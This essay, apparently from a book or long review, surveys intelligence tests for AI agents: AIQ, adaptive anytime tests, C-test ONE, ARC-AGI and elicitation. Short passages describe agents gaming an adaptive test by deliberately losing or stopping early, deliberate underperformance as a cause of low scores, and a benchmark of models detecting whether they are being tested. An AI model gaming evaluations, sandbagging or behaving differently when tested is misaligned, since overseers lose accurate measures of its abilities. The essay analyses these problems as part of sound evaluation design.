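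MC-AIXI's results differed more, and Vadinský didn't know which settings the original experiment had used, so he tried 840 combinations. The worst group of settings averaged about 27 points at 100,000 steps and the best about 52. Planning only one step ahead was among the settings that lowered scores most. The 25-point gap between versions of the same program is larger than most differences between agents on the test, so an AIQ score describes an agent with particular settings.

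Legg and Veness reported much the same results when they varied the number of available symbols, which also changes the number of actions. In Vadinský's experiments, however, all scores except Freq's fell as the number of actions grew, and the agents' ranking changed. Vadinský suggests that the agents' settings may have suited the five-symbol version too closely. Giving the agents more to observe made little difference, except to MC-AIXI.

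Vadinský concludes that the AIQ test seems reliable but depends on the reference machine and its settings, and that the small differences between agents may mean the environments are still too simple. In *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018), which reviews the alternatives, Vadinský nevertheless called AIQ the most suitable candidate for a practical test.

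Researchers have since applied the AIQ test to newer learning programs. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) compared Q-learning with two deep reinforcement learning methods, which train neural networks by reward. All three reached similar maximum scores given enough training time but differed widely when training was short. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvorák, 2025) extended this work to Q-learning with a neural network. The similar maximum scores again suggest that AIQ separates these programs mainly by how fast they learn.

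### A test that adapts to the agent

People can't take a test this long. At four seconds per action, 10,000 environments of 100,000 steps each would take a person about 127 years without sleep. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposes an anytime test, which an evaluator can stop at any moment and still get an estimate.

They object to drawing environments with probability 2^(−K) because they estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95% of the weight. The problem was less severe in AIQ, where a substantial share of the programs had 20 symbols or more. But Legg and Veness found that programs with fewer than five symbols weren't very interesting, while many with 30 seemed incomprehensible to them.

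Hernández-Orallo and Dowe allow only environments that can distinguish between agents. Acting at random must earn 0 on average, and the agent must always be able to affect its later rewards, even if it can't undo an earlier mistake. Many positions in draughts fail this second condition because every move loses. An evaluator could fix this by giving a player more points for losing in 45 moves than in 25.

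The complexity of an environment is the length of its program plus the logarithm of the longest time it takes to respond, minimised over all programs that produce it. Unlike K, this measure can be computed if the evaluator limits the number of steps, and it also makes slow environments less likely.

The test starts with a complexity of 1 and a time limit of one microsecond. The agent interacts with an environment until time runs out and gets an average reward between −1 and 1. The evaluator then makes the next time limit 50% longer and sets

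new complexity = old complexity × (1 + reward ÷ 2)

If an agent earns a reward of 0.4 in an environment of complexity 10, the next environment has complexity 12. If it earns −0.4, the next has complexity 8. No environment appears twice, and if the evaluator runs out of environments at one level, the complexity goes up by 1. The final score is the unweighted average of all the rewards.

A plain average makes sense here because agents that earn more also face harder environments. If we ignore any extra increases, an agent that earns 0.1 in each of 50 environments reaches a complexity of about 11.5, while one that earns 0.05 reaches about 3.4.

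Making the change in complexity proportional to the reward also prevents a form of cheating. If complexity simply rose after a success and fell after a failure, an agent could alternate between earning 1 in an easy environment and deliberately losing 0.01 in the next, keeping its average reward at about 0.5 without facing harder environments. Under the proportional rule, a reward of 1 raises the complexity from 10 to 15, and the agent has to accept a reward of −0.67 to get back to 10, so its average over the two is only 0.17.

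An agent can also inflate its score by acting quickly until its average reward happens to be good, and then stopping. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore count fewer of the agent's steps the longer it has been idle. If an agent takes ten actions in two seconds and then waits until the ten-second limit, only its first two actions count.

The time limits are harder to justify. Suppose a person needs about a second to act. The first 35 environments take three seconds in total, and each ends before the person can act, so each counts as 0. A test of about 21 minutes contains 50 environments, which leaves 15. If the person averages 0.1 in those 15, their score for the whole test is 0.03, while a program fast enough to average 0.1 in all 50 would score 0.1.

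Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that speed matters less in longer tests, but under this rule the effect of speed shrinks very slowly. Even a century of testing would include only about 86 environments, 35 of which would still count as 0 for the person. An evaluator can avoid this by starting with a longer time limit, as they allow, but has to know something about the agent's speed to choose one.

### People against a simple learning program

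In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the test to a Q-learning program and to 20 students and staff from a university department. They dropped the adaptive difficulty and the time limits, so the experiment is better evidence about this kind of environment than about the anytime procedure.

Each environment had three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved between the cells in fixed, repeating patterns and left positive and negative rewards behind. Participants saw everything on the screen but had to work out which character was which. The designers used neutral symbols, since a skull for Evil would have given people an advantage. Each test had seven environments and 350 steps in total, and took a person about 20 minutes.

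The people earned an average reward of 0.237 and Q-learning earned 0.259, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 0.05 in favour of the people to 0.09 in favour of Q-learning. A large human advantage in these environments is therefore unlikely, though the experiment doesn't establish that the two were equally good.

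Insa-Cabrera and colleagues regard this as a failure of the test, since they don't consider Q-learning very intelligent. One possible cause is that they had tuned the program to this kind of environment. They tried 400 combinations of two settings, each in 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps, for a total of four billion steps. The program still had to learn each new environment from scratch, but it did so at a rate the researchers knew to be suitable. Repeating the experiment with standard settings would show how much the tuning helped.

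The test may also have been too short or too easy, but Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubt that a longer one would favour people. Q-learning needs many steps to learn, so a longer test would help it, and the participants already found some of the most complex patterns very difficult. The environments gave people little chance to reuse what they had learned in earlier ones, and they might do better if they could.

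Legg and Veness suspect that the environments are the cause, because simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. The results partly support this. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by how far a standard compression program could shorten the characters' pattern of moves. Rewards fell as complexity rose, with a correlation of −0.44 for Q-learning but only −0.26 for people, so complexity seems to have mattered less to people. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the 20 participants, however, since the Q-learning program was the same every time.

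The test also left out social intelligence, the subject of *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012). Good and Evil repeat the same moves whatever the participant does, so people's skill in dealing with others could not help them. Replacing the two characters with opponents that react would show whether this matters, but if people then won, the result might reflect their experience with opponents more than a general ability to learn.

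### Why these tests have told us little about language models

The agents in the AIQ studies are reinforcement learning programs, which can take millions of steps with little compute. A language model would have to make 10 million decisions to complete 10,000 environments of 1,000 steps each. At a tenth of a cent per decision, that would cost $10,000, or $1 million if each environment ran for 100,000 steps.

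The evaluator would also have to decide how the model remembers what has happened. Q-learning updates its table after every step. A language model normally doesn't change while people use it, so it can learn only from the record in its input. After 100,000 steps, that record contains 300,000 actions, observations and rewards. The evaluator could supply all of it, only the latest part, or notes the model has written, and each choice may produce a different score. If the model is allowed to run code, it could write a Q-learning program to choose its actions, and the score would then mostly measure Q-learning's performance.

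A more basic limitation is that a language model can use almost nothing it has learned from text when it is tested on random BF programs. This is deliberate, because the test is supposed to measure learning without prior knowledge. But most people want language models to write, explain or program, and nobody has shown that AIQ scores predict how well the models do these things. Most developers have turned to tasks designed by people. Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel* describes one example, ARC-AGI-3, which tests AI agents by having them play video games.

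### Signs that an implementation is failing

An evaluator can find many faults in a test by running agents whose results are easy to predict. If the random agent's score differs from 0 by more than the sampling error, the program probably assigns rewards incorrectly. If Freq, which ignores observations, scores close to the best agent, the environments mostly reward finding one good action and repeating it. This is worth checking because Freq's score stayed steady in Vadinský's experiments with more actions. The evaluator can also count the environments in which every agent earns the same reward, since these add to the test's running time without helping to tell agents apart.

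Discarding slow programs can make the comparison between agents unfair, because a program may respond within the time limit to one agent's actions but not to another's. If the evaluator drops the program only for the second agent, the two agents are tested on different environments, so the evaluator must drop it for both. The evaluator should also check whether the ranking stays the same with a higher time limit and with a new sample of programs. If a new sample reverses the ranking, the test used too few environments to separate the agents. In an adaptive test, rewards should fall as the estimated complexity rises. If they don't, the test isn't adjusting the difficulty.

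Finally, the evaluator can check whether the ranking agrees with what people already believe about the agents. In his master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) explicitly aimed to find out whether the difference in scores between people and Q-learning matched the expected difference in intelligence. Such a check can expose a bad test, but Legg and Veness acknowledge that no experiment can confirm that an intelligence test is correct. The check also requires knowing in advance which agent is more intelligent. Researchers had other evidence about people and Q-learning, so when the two scored similarly, it was reasonable to conclude that the test was at fault. If two unfamiliar agents scored similarly, they could just as well be similarly intelligent.

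## Building test items when the formula cannot be computed

Randomly generated programs make poor test items for people and language models. An evaluator can use items with recognisable patterns instead, but then has to know how hard each item is. For his C-tests, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo calculates difficulty from a formal theory. The AI researcher François Chollet used theory only as a guide in designing the ARC puzzles and relies on human solvers to show how hard they are.

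### Levin complexity

Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of difficulty because no procedure can compute it and because it ignores how long a program runs. Levin complexity, written Kt, includes the running time:

Kt = the smallest value of (program length in bits + log₂ of the steps it runs)

An object's Levin complexity is the smallest value of program length in bits plus log₂ of the number of steps, over all programs that produce the object. Suppose two programs print the same sequence. One is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 (2¹⁰) steps, for a total of 20 + 10 = 30. The other is 15 bits long and takes 2⁴⁰ steps, for a total of 15 + 40 = 55. The sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, which counts only program length, is then at most 15 bits, and its Levin complexity is at most 30.

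An evaluator can compute Kt because the search is finite. After finding a program with a total of 30, the evaluator needs to check only programs that could have a lower total. A 25-bit program, for example, would have to finish in fewer than 32 steps. The evaluator can stop each program at its limit instead of waiting for one that may run forever.

Kt also bounds the work of finding a pattern. Levin's universal search runs all programs side by side, and each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. A 20-bit program gets about one step in every 2²⁰, so if it needs 2¹⁰ steps, it finishes after about 2³⁰ steps of the whole search. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 30, which is the program's total in the Kt formula (20 + 10). Each additional bit of Kt therefore doubles the time the search may need. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) uses this connection to explain why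 the series aaaaaaa seems easier than aacaeag.

Someone who has seen similar patterns before may need far less time than this. Kt also depends on the reference machine. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) notes that switching machines changes Kt by at most a constant only if the machines can simulate each other in linear time, meaning that simulation slows a program down by at most a fixed factor.

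### The C-test

Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the original C-test in 1998. The test taker continues a series of letters, as in many IQ tests. Programs for a minimal computer generate the series, and the difficulty of each series is its Kt.

A complicated enough rule can continue any series in any way. For example, a polynomial can continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58. The designers therefore required every item to be "unquestionable", meaning that no program of about the same length as the best one may fit the letters shown but predict a different continuation. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives an example of a series that passes and one that fails.

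The series a, b, c, a passes, and the answer is b. "Repeat a, b, c" is a very short program, and a program that continued with another letter would need extra instructions.

The series a, b, b, c, c fails as a test item because two rules of about equal length fit it and give different next letters. One rule prints the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times, so the next letter is c. The other prints a once and every later letter twice, so the next letter is d. Showing a sixth letter would rule out one of them.

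In the C-test described by Hernández-Orallo (2014) in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, each level of difficulty has the same number of series. The share of series solved at each level is multiplied by a weight, and the score is the sum of the results. The theory supplies the levels, but the evaluator has to choose the weights, and that choice can change who scores higher. Suppose one person solves every series on levels 1 to 3 and none on levels 4 and 5, while another solves half the series on all five levels. If every level has a weight of 1, the first person leads by 3 to 2.5. If each level's weight equals its number, the second leads by 7.5 to 6.

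People's success on the test fell as Kt rose and was very low from about level 8 upward. Their results also correlated with their scores on an IQ test. The experiments were preliminary but encouraging, because the designers had calculated each item's difficulty without using human results.

In a letter series, the program that generates the letters is also the pattern the test taker has to find. This isn't true of environments in general, since a complex environment can be easy. Hernández-Orallo therefore wants to measure an environment's difficulty by the complexity of the simplest acceptable policy.

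### A language model as the reference machine

The minimal computer of 1998 has no built-in facts about the world, so a program that prints the months would have to spell out all twelve names, which would make an easy series look hard. In 2026 Hernández-Orallo published a new version, C-test ONE, with a language model as the reference machine. A program is now a phrase such as "months of the year", and running it means prompting the model with that phrase.

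The length of a phrase depends on how predictable it is. A token, which is a word or part of a word, costs 1 bit if the model gives it a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits if the probability is 1/1,024. A phrase of three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/16 and 1/1,024 costs 1 + 4 + 10 = 15 bits. The model has already read the visible part of the sequence, so a hint costs less if the sequence suggests it. The running time is the number of tokens the model writes, including its reasoning. The difficulty of an item is then

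bits in the cheapest hint that works + log₂ of the tokens used

An item goes through five steps:

1. A mid-sized model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invents a rule on a theme such as months or chess openings.
2. The same model follows the rule several times from scratch. The item stays in only if the results agree.
3. Gemini then looks for shorter statements of the rule and for rival rules that fit the visible terms but continue differently. If a rival costs no more than the shortest statement plus a tolerance, the item has to show more terms. The tolerance is the cost of the cheapest way to add an exception to a rule, or about 21 bits on the main reference machine.
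4. A small model, Qwen3-14B, gets the visible terms together with one hint at a time. If a hint leads it to the right continuation, the item is certified, and the cheapest such hint determines the difficulty.
5. The models taking the test see the terms without a hint and have to give the next five. All five must be right.

In step 4, the small model only has to follow a description of the answer rather than solve the item, so a weak model can help set problems for much stronger ones.

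One item begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday" and alternates between Michelin star levels, basic tastes and days of the week. Its 13 visible terms include only four of the five tastes. Without a hint, Qwen3-14B returned to "sweet" instead of giving "umami". It made the same mistake with the hint "basic tastes" (30.8 bits). The hint "5 basic tastes" (31.6 bits) led it to the right answer after 1,184 tokens, which add 10.2 bits, so the item's difficulty is 41.8 bits. The models that took the test answered correctly in 14 of 36 attempts, and their most common mistake was also to return to "sweet".

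### Results for twelve models

The pipeline produced 151 items, and Qwen3-14B certified 51 of them. Twelve language models attempted each item three times. They ranged from OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which are small enough to run locally, to Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Difficulty in bits | Items | Success, all twelve | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
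| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79 (95% confidence interval −0.87 to −0.67). Hernández-Orallo also estimated each model's ability as the difficulty at which it would solve half the items. Ten of the models also appear in Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and their rankings on the two measures correlated at +0.76. A test made only of sequences therefore ranks these models much as a broad collection of benchmarks does.

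GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model. Its estimated success rate falls below one third at about 190 bits, while the hardest certified item is at 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo regards the range in between as room to measure stronger models. The evidence for this range is thin, because it contains only ten items. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most of its attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 56%, so its true success rate in this range could be well above one third.

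I would also question what some of the hardest items measure.

In one test item, each term is a snooker ball followed by a number. The fourth ball is brown, worth 4 points. The rule multiplies 4 by 4, squares the result to get 256, adds up the digits to get 13, adds 4 to get 17 and reverses the digits, so the term is "brown 71". If the reversed number is even, the rule also halves it. Qwen3-14B continued the sequence correctly only when given essentially the whole rule, which put the item's difficulty at 303 bits. No model solved the item in any of 36 attempts.

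Knowing the 60 visible terms shortens the description of this rule by only 12 bits, so they contain hardly any clues to it. Certification shows that the rule produces the answer, but not that any solver could infer the rule from the terms. Universal search would eventually find the rule, after something like 2³⁰³ steps. An agent far more intelligent than GPT-5.6 Sol might fail the item too.

### Errors in the calculated difficulty

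The calculated difficulty is only an upper bound, because nobody can try every possible hint. One item uses reversed month names, such as "hcr3" for March. The hint "Month names reversed", at 39.5 bits, worked. The pipeline never tried "Months spelled backwards", which comes to 37.2 bits and would probably have worked too. Larger errors occur when Qwen3-14B doesn't recall a list and the hint has to include the list itself. Two of the ten hardest items are of this kind, and the six strongest models solved one in 61% of attempts and the other in 78%. If most strong models solve a supposedly hard item, that is a sign of such an error.

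The estimate can also be too low. Some calculations, such as the hash functions used in cryptography, are easy to carry out but practically impossible to reverse. A rule based on one would be short, but nobody could infer it from its output. The test contained no such items because Qwen3-14B can't calculate a hash without tools, and it had none.

The search for rival rules also missed some cases. One item used the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers, but the five terms shown were all below 10, so the ordinary Fibonacci numbers fitted equally well. These flaws show up when many models give the same wrong answer. Removing the three flawed items strengthens the correlation with success from −0.79 to −0.84, but Hernández-Orallo found them only after seeing the results, so −0.79 is the fairer figure.

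An item's difficulty also depends on the reference model. The item with reversed months has a difficulty of 50 bits under Qwen3-14B, 114 under the smaller Qwen3-8B and 128 under Phi-4-reasoning. The correlation between difficulty and success drops to −0.53 with Qwen3-8B and −0.72 with Phi-4-reasoning, each on a smaller set of items. The ranking of the twelve models hardly changes, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between the three versions. However, all three reference machines are small language models, and a very different machine might produce a different ranking. Hernández-Orallo also checked two reference machines and found that each fit its own scale better than the other's, so he doesn't rank reference machines alongside the other models.

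Levin's time term contributes very little so far. Leaving out the tokens and counting only the bits in the hint changes the correlation from −0.79 to −0.78. Even 12,000 tokens add less than 14 bits, while the hints for hard items are hundreds of bits long. A much cruder measure, the number of characters in the original rule, gives a correlation of −0.68. The calculated difficulty has a clearer advantage on the harder half of the items, where its correlation with the success of the six strongest models is −0.48, compared with −0.31 for the character count.

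C-test ONE also covers only sequences, mostly based on English words and Western culture. The test taker never has to explore, choose what to observe or recover from a mistake. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* mentions the same criticism of the original C-test, that its environments are passive.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game, so we can infer that they are good at learning. But a chess program may owe all its skill to its programmers, in which case its wins reflect their intelligence.

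Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, a task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and the full definition averages such contributions over a range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that the training examples don't reveal. Prior knowledge is what the system already had when it started, and experience is the relevant information it took in while learning. Suppose two systems reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. If prior knowledge and experience add up to 0.5 for one and 2 for the other, the first contributes 0.8 and the second only 0.2.

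Nobody can calculate the numbers in Chollet's formula for a real system, because he defines them with algorithmic information theory, using the lengths of shortest programs. To measure a person's prior knowledge, an evaluator would need the shortest program that solves the task and the shortest one that solves it with that person's brain as a starting point. For a language model, the starting point would be billions of learned parameters. No general procedure finds either program, and nobody can write down the contents of a brain.

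### Puzzles in place of the formula

Chollet published his definition of intelligence with a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red.

The puzzles are meant to hold constant the prior knowledge and experience that the formula would have to measure. They require only basic geometry and what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, which limits test takers' experience. If all test takers really had the same prior knowledge and experience, those who solved more puzzles would be more efficient learners.

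Both assumptions have turned out to be weak. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that basic brute-force search through programs could have reached 49% as early as 2020, so a system could solve about half the test without learning efficiently. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combines several rules in one puzzle. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 in the original test, and the designers tried the puzzles on more than 400 people to make sure they were solvable. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports a winning score of 24% in the 2025 competition, which limited computing resources.

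Training is the more serious problem. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains how a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, and then train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, a new one is fairly familiar to the model. The foundation believes that this has happened, deliberately or not. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, which is ARC's colour code, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The model was evidently familiar with the format, but this doesn't show that it had seen the hidden puzzles. In Chollet's formula, the extra training would count as experience and so lower the result, but the ARC score makes no such adjustment and rises with the number of correct answers.

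### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by trying things. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels build on what the agent learned in earlier ones. The game waits while the agent thinks, so quick reactions don't help.

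The score depends on how many moves an agent needs on its first encounter with a game, compared with a human baseline. It is calculated level by level and averaged over a hidden set of games. An agent that needs 300 moves for a level that takes people 30 may complete it but still falls far short of the baseline. To beat the test, an agent has to be at least as efficient as people on average. An agent that scores 60% may therefore have completed more than 60% of the games, but with too many moves.

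Counting moves penalizes blind trial and error, and the designers also checked that up to a million random moves wouldn't complete any level after the introductory one. But like any count of actions, the score leaves out computation. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning steps, tool calls and retries inside the model don't count toward the score.

The results have risen quickly:

| Test | When | System | Score |
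|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition entry | 55.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best frontier model | below 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The ARC Prize Foundation reported the scores for Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and the score for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Astra reached 99.9% with a different harness, the software around the model. The competition entries had far less computing power than the commercial models, so the table shows the scores achieved at each date, not how fast one kind of system improved.

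Scores are low at launch partly because of how the designers choose their items. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim of every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Such tasks are good for finding weaknesses, but they exaggerate the general gap between people and machines, just as a test of mental arithmetic with ten-digit numbers would exaggerate it in favor of machines.

### Calculated difficulty or human solvers

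Hernández-Orallo objects that the theory behind ARC plays "no operative role" in the test, since people design most items by hand and human performance determines their difficulty. He is largely right, because no term of Chollet's formula enters the score. The theory does play a small part in selecting the games for ARC-AGI-3. To check that two games are different enough, the designers test whether one program can solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This use of program length doesn't affect a game's difficulty or an agent's score.

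When people with no special training solve a puzzle, they show that its clues are sufficient for a solver with ordinary knowledge, which certification can't show. Nobody has such evidence for the snooker item. A human baseline also makes the score easier to interpret, since most readers have a better idea of what a person can do than of what 190 bits means.

Using people as the baseline also sets an upper limit on scores. Once two systems play every game as efficiently as the baseline, the test can no longer show which is better, and Astra's 99.9% suggests that this point may be close. A scale in bits has no such limit, and C-test ONE can produce new items without waiting for anyone to solve them. But a developer could still train a model on millions of similar sequences, as the foundation suspects developers did with ARC, because Hernández-Orallo has published his code and a program can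 check the answers.

Evaluators could use each of the two methods to check the other. Hernández-Orallo suggests applying his search for rival rules to existing tests such as ARC, which could reveal puzzles with more than one reasonable answer. Evaluators could also give people the C-test ONE items, which he has tried only on language models. If people's success also falls as the number of bits rises, evaluators will have more reason to trust the scale for items that nobody can yet solve. If people find many 40-bit items harder than 150-bit ones, the scale probably measures difficulty for language models rather than difficulty in general.

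## Getting the agent to perform at its best

Suppose a child gets 12 out of 30 puzzles right on a matrix-reasoning test. Each puzzle shows a grid of shapes with one missing, and the child picks the missing shape from eight options. Blind guessing would get about 4 right, so he can evidently solve some of them. But he finds the test boring and spends much of it looking out of the window. He gets 22 right on a second set of 30 equally hard puzzles when he is given a sticker for every correct answer.

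The first score records his performance, which is what he did on the day. The second is a better estimate of his capability, which is what he could do under good conditions, though he might do even better after more sleep. Unless an agent was lucky or cheated, a success shows that it can do the task under the conditions of the test. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because failures have several possible explanations.

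| Explanation | Example | What the evaluator can try |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The child can't find the pattern | Ruling out the other explanations |
| Misunderstanding | He picks the shape he likes best | Explaining again, with a solved example |
| Unsuitable interface | He is colour-blind and the shapes differ in colour | Presenting the puzzles differently |
| Lack of motivation | He is bored | Offering a reward |
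| Too few attempts | He pressed the wrong key and couldn't go back | Allowing more time or more tries |
| Deliberate underperformance | He wants to stay out of the advanced class | Comparing the score with his schoolwork |

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get a system to perform as well as it can. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its techniques include better prompts, access to tools, picking the best of several answers, and having several copies of a model criticise each other's work. According to research that AISI cites, such techniques can improve performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold.

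### Instructions and practice

Instructions that suit one agent may not suit another. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked language models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. An earlier study had asked every model the same five questions, which were chosen because they worked well for GPT-4.1. *EvalDetectBench* instead searched a list of 20 questions for the best combination of up to five for each model. Each model's score was roughly the probability that it finds a random test transcript more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some models scored up to 0.08 lower with the fixed questions than with the questions chosen for them, but GPT-5.4 did about equally well with either set.

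Li and colleagues chose the questions using a fifth of the transcripts and checked them on the rest. If an evaluator tries many prompts on the test itself and reports the best score, that score will partly reflect luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, whichever of 20 prompts the evaluator uses. On a test of 100 questions, the best of the 20 scores will typically be about 59%.

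The evaluator also has to decide how much practice to allow. A few practice puzzles make sure the child knows what to do, but a month of them teaches him to solve matrix puzzles, so his score is weaker evidence of how well he handles unfamiliar problems. Training on millions of ARC-style puzzles may have had the same effect on language models. If the evaluator wants to know whether an agent can do a particular job, it makes sense to allow as much practice as the job would. To compare how well two agents learn, the evaluator has to give both the same amount of practice.

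### Tools and the harness

A language model only produces text. The harness, which many researchers call a scaffold, passes that text to tools, returns the results and controls what the model can remember.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves tasks such as searching the web and reading files. In the simplest harness, the model alternated between thinking and acting. In the second, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out from a fresh prompt. The third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress.

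On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst harness, while GPT-5.5's differed by about 6. Opus was the strongest of the three Anthropic models and gained the most on these questions, although Starace had predicted that the harness would matter less for stronger models.

The 28-point gap is a rough figure. It excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves it to 14 points. The simplest harness also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

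Other studies have found effects of similar size. Starace cites a 2025 forecast by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. He also cites a study of 33 harnesses by Ndzomga (2026), which found that scores became harder to predict when the harness changed but the order of the agents stayed stable. A ranking may therefore be more reliable than the scores behind it, provided that evaluators put similar effort into every model. They don't always do so. In its time-horizon study, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent two to three weeks of engineers' time tuning harnesses for two models and less on the others.

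*ReCreate* (2026) compares five harnesses that all used GPT-4o to work on 300 software problems. The best harness solved 147 problems, at least one of the five solved 184, and all five solved only 52. *ReCreate* attributes the 37 problems that the best harness missed but others solved to the limits of that harness's design. But using five harnesses also gives the model five attempts at each problem, and a model often solves different problems when it runs again in the same harness. Running the best harness five times would show how many of the 37 it could solve by trying again.

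### The number of attempts

If an agent has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it fails all five attempts with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. It therefore has about a 67% chance of solving the task within five attempts.

This calculation doesn't work for every agent that scores 20%. An agent might solve the same fifth of the tasks every time and never solve the rest, and so still score 20% after five attempts. With five independent attempts at each task, an average of 20% can become anything from 20% to 67%, depending on how the successes are spread over the tasks. The evaluator has to run the extra attempts to find out how much the score rises.

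Someone also has to recognise the correct attempt. This is easy when the task is to open a safe, but hard when it is to diagnose an illness. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers in one run. In some runs the system told the model whether each answer was correct, and in others only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, a much larger compute budget than usual raised scores by 15.5 points with feedback on correctness and by 8.3 points without it.

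Both figures give credit if any answer was correct. When only the first or last answer counted, the models did worse on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A doctor who asks such a model for advice sees only its last answer, so the score for that answer is more relevant.

A larger token budget helps more on some tests than on others. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, although McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, raising it from about 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. If an agent's score is still rising when the budget runs out, it may have failed some tasks only because it needed more tokens.

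An agent with a limited token budget will run out on long tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a cybersecurity exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated the length of the cybersecurity tasks, measured in human working time, that the leading models could complete 80% of the time. The estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so testing with a small budget can also make progress look slower than it is.

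More attempts also make a lucky success more likely. McFadyen and colleagues therefore counted a model as able to do a task only if it solved the task in at least two of five runs. This rule is strict, because a model with a 20% chance of success per run would meet it only about 26% of the time. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can ever do something dangerous may prefer to count a single success and then check how it happened.

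### Where the agent ends and its equipment begins

On the same day in September 2026, ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and it carries forward only the notes a model saves from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it gets long.

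| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The two best scores come from different reasoning settings, but the Provider Adapter beats the Standard harness by at least 35 points at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

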